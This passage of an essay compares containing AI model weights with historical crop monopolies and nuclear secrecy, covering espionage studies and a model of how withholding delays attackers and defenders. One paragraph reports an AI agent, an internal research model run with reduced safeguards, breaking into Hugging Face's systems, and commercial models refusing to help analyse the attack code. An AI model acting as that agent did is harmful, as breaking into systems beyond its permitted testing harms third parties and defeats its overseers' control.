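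A fairer test would look at everything a state's spies brought home, including the useless material. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) does this for East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants in the West supplied. The database lists 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, according to BSE's summary of the study, *The benefits of industrial espionage*. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to match the items to industries, then measured whether East German industries that received more information closed more of the productivity gap with their West German counterparts.

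Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without its spies, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the share was 50 per cent, for example, it would have been about 43 per cent without them. Most of the gain came from a small number of valuable items, and it was largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West.

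Spying therefore helped East Germany, but the country was still well behind after twenty years of it. East Germany had a planned economy and faced trade embargoes, so the effect may be a different size for a modern company. The finding about closeness to the frontier is more useful, because it supports the idea of absorptive capacity with evidence that does not come from famous thefts. It also implies that China's AI companies, which are only months behind, would gain more from stolen information than most others.

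### How seeds and files differ

Thiéry de Menonville's insects needed daily care and died out soon after he did, whereas a stolen file needs no care and can be copied exactly. This makes weights harder to contain than any crop, because a thief's later mistakes rarely undo the theft.

Model weights, unlike crops, need no particular climate, but AI developers lose little by this because climate protected plant monopolies less than one might expect. Beinart and Middleton cite the biologist Mark Williamson, who found that a matching climate was a rather weak predictor of whether a species would establish itself in a new place. Pests and changes to the land often mattered more, as Ford learned on the Tapajós. AI developers also have a protection that plant holders lacked, in export controls on chips. On balance this difference favours containment, at least against countries and groups that cannot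 buy or smuggle many chips.

The records of stolen plants and stolen weights are biased in different ways. People remember the crop thefts that worked, so the crop histories make containment look worse than it was. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft of weights can go unnoticed, and the public is more likely to hear about thieves who got caught and leakers who published what they took. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights by a state may therefore make containment look better than it is. Anyone who compares the two records directly will overestimate how much better AI companies are doing than the old monopolies.

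Models also go out of date within months, whereas Java was still growing trees from Ledger's variety in 1930, sixty-five years after Mamani delivered the seed. This short useful life helps the defender, unless the thief uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, as in the worked example of a single theft. It does not help against an attacker with a modest aim, because a model that can break into a neglected hospital network today will still be able to after better models appear.

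### Who gains when a monopoly ends

The end of a crop monopoly was usually good for buyers. Dyers paid less for cochineal and drivers paid less for tyres, and quinine reached far more people than the wild Andean trees could have supplied. The original producers were left worse off. Oaxaca, one of Mexico's most prosperous provinces under Spain, became one of its poorest states. The collectors' governments were not trying to help buyers everywhere, though. King's Collections' *A globalised economy of plants* describes the transfers of tea and cinchona as a great benefit to the European imperial powers.

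Supporters of containing AI fear that some buyers might use a model to attack a power grid or gain a military advantage. Someone can consistently think that the Dutch were wrong to hoard cloves and that a company would be right to guard a model that can help design weapons. The contrast isn't complete, because quinine also protected the soldiers of colonial armies, and cheap AI would help many people just as cheap quinine did. The histories can show how a monopoly broke without showing whether it should have lasted.

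Whether withholding a model makes people safer depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for three groups: well-equipped attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and the many organisations and volunteers who defend computer systems. While a developer withholds its model, each group looks for a substitute, and might build, steal or distil one, or download a foreign one.

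Each group has a rate *λ*, which makes its average wait for a substitute 1/*λ* years. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately, so if the model is worth *q* to a group, publication adds an average of

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to what that group would have had by then. In Commey's main example, the well-equipped attackers have a rate of 0.95, an average wait of a little over a year. The defenders have a rate of 0.70, an average wait of seventeen months. After a year, the attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more.

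Opportunistic attackers, however, can neither build a model nor steal one, so their rate is close to zero and withholding shuts them out almost completely. In this example, withholding holds back opportunistic attackers the most, small defenders next and capable states the least. Different guesses for the rates can reverse the order of small defenders and capable states. With a rate of 0.2 for capable states and 1.5 for small defenders, publication would add nearly four times as much to the states as to the defenders.

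Commey adds up the rates at which a group could obtain a substitute by each route, which helps show what better security can achieve. Suppose a rival state would take eight months on average to build an equal model, a rate of 1.5 a year, and two years on average to steal one, a rate of 0.5 a year. The combined rate is 2 a year, so the state waits six months on average. Perfect security would prevent the theft and lengthen the average wait to eight months. The same security would be worth far more against a country that cannot build such a model.

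A developer can also give the model to chosen defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This creates a head start only if they finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute. If defenders install protection at a rate *μ*, the chance that they get there first is at most

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*)

If attackers need six months on average and electricity companies need two years to update their systems, the formula gives 0.5 / 2.5, so even an unlimited head start would protect an electricity company in time only once in five. In Commey's main example, defenders take less than five months on average, and a one-year head start works 70 per cent of the time.

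Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, speed, benefits and the harm from not being able to recall a published model. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy performed best, first with the main range of assumptions and then with a wider one.

| Policy | Main range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18% | 32% |
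| Give it to chosen defenders, then publish | 31% | 24% |
| Publish it with safeguards | 44% | 33% |
| Publish it with minimal restrictions | 7% | 11% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument, not from data, so these shares are not probabilities. The wider range nearly doubles the share for control, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of numbers. Control does best when opportunistic misuse would be common and strong attackers would be slow to find substitutes. Commey also points out that a company earns money by controlling a model whether or not this protects anyone, which is a good reason to ask for evidence when a developer says it is withholding a model for safety.

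Defenders have lost out in at least one case. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later identified the main model responsible as one of its own internal research models, which was running with reduced safeguards during tests of its hacking ability. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models it tried first refused requests that contained real attack code, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves. Nobody knows how often this happens, and a trusted-access scheme for emergency teams might have solved the problem without anyone publishing model weights.

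### Nuclear weapons as the other comparison

Writers on AI and security compare AI to nuclear weapons far more often than to spices. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Unlike the crop trades, that history involves a technology that could kill on an enormous scale. Writers on AI have also taken from it a developed theory of how rival powers deter each other, and the idea of controlling a physical input, with chips in place of enriched uranium and plutonium.

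Nuclear history is also a harder test of secrecy than any plantation. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that AI companies with security as strict as the project's would still lose their key ideas about as fast as the project did.

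The nuclear comparison breaks down over copying. A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material, which takes large factories to produce and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. AI chips are much harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles a published model that anyone can download. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies build AI and sell it to the public for thousands of ordinary purposes. The crop trades are closer in these respects, since they involved trading companies, paying customers and seeds that multiply. They also provide several cases to compare, though the sample is biased. There has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell which parts of its outcome were luck.

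The histories of nuclear weapons and rubber suggest that rivals help contain something only after each of them has it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear materials under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible once the two powers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The Dutch stayed out of Britain's rubber scheme in 1922 but in 1934 joined a common one that banned members from exporting planting material. China is therefore unlikely to help with controls designed to hold it back, but it might cooperate in keeping dangerous models from criminal groups.

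### What still holds

The crop histories are a biased sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often containment fails. Models also go out of date too quickly for timescales of decades to apply to them. The histories are more reliable evidence of how people break monopolies, because that does not depend on counting cases. Thiéry de Menonville broke the most durable monopoly, on cochineal, in much the same way as others were broken. Officials who enjoyed his company let him stay, and he bought the insects from the people who raised them. People with legitimate access therefore remain the most likely source of leaked weights and know-how.

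The claim that a theft's value depends largely on the thief's own abilities has the best support, because the East German evidence agrees with the plantation evidence, but it does not cover an attacker who needs only one working copy. The case for controlling a bottleneck also holds, as long as buyers have no good substitute. The cochineal trade also shows that a holder can guard its asset successfully for centuries and still lose the market to somebody who makes an equivalent.

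France got live cochineal but soon lost it, so a determined state does not always get what it wants. The crop histories cannot show whether a particular model should be contained. That depends on how long each kind of attacker would need to find a substitute and how long defenders would need to put working protection in place. Commey lists both among the quantities nobody has yet measured.
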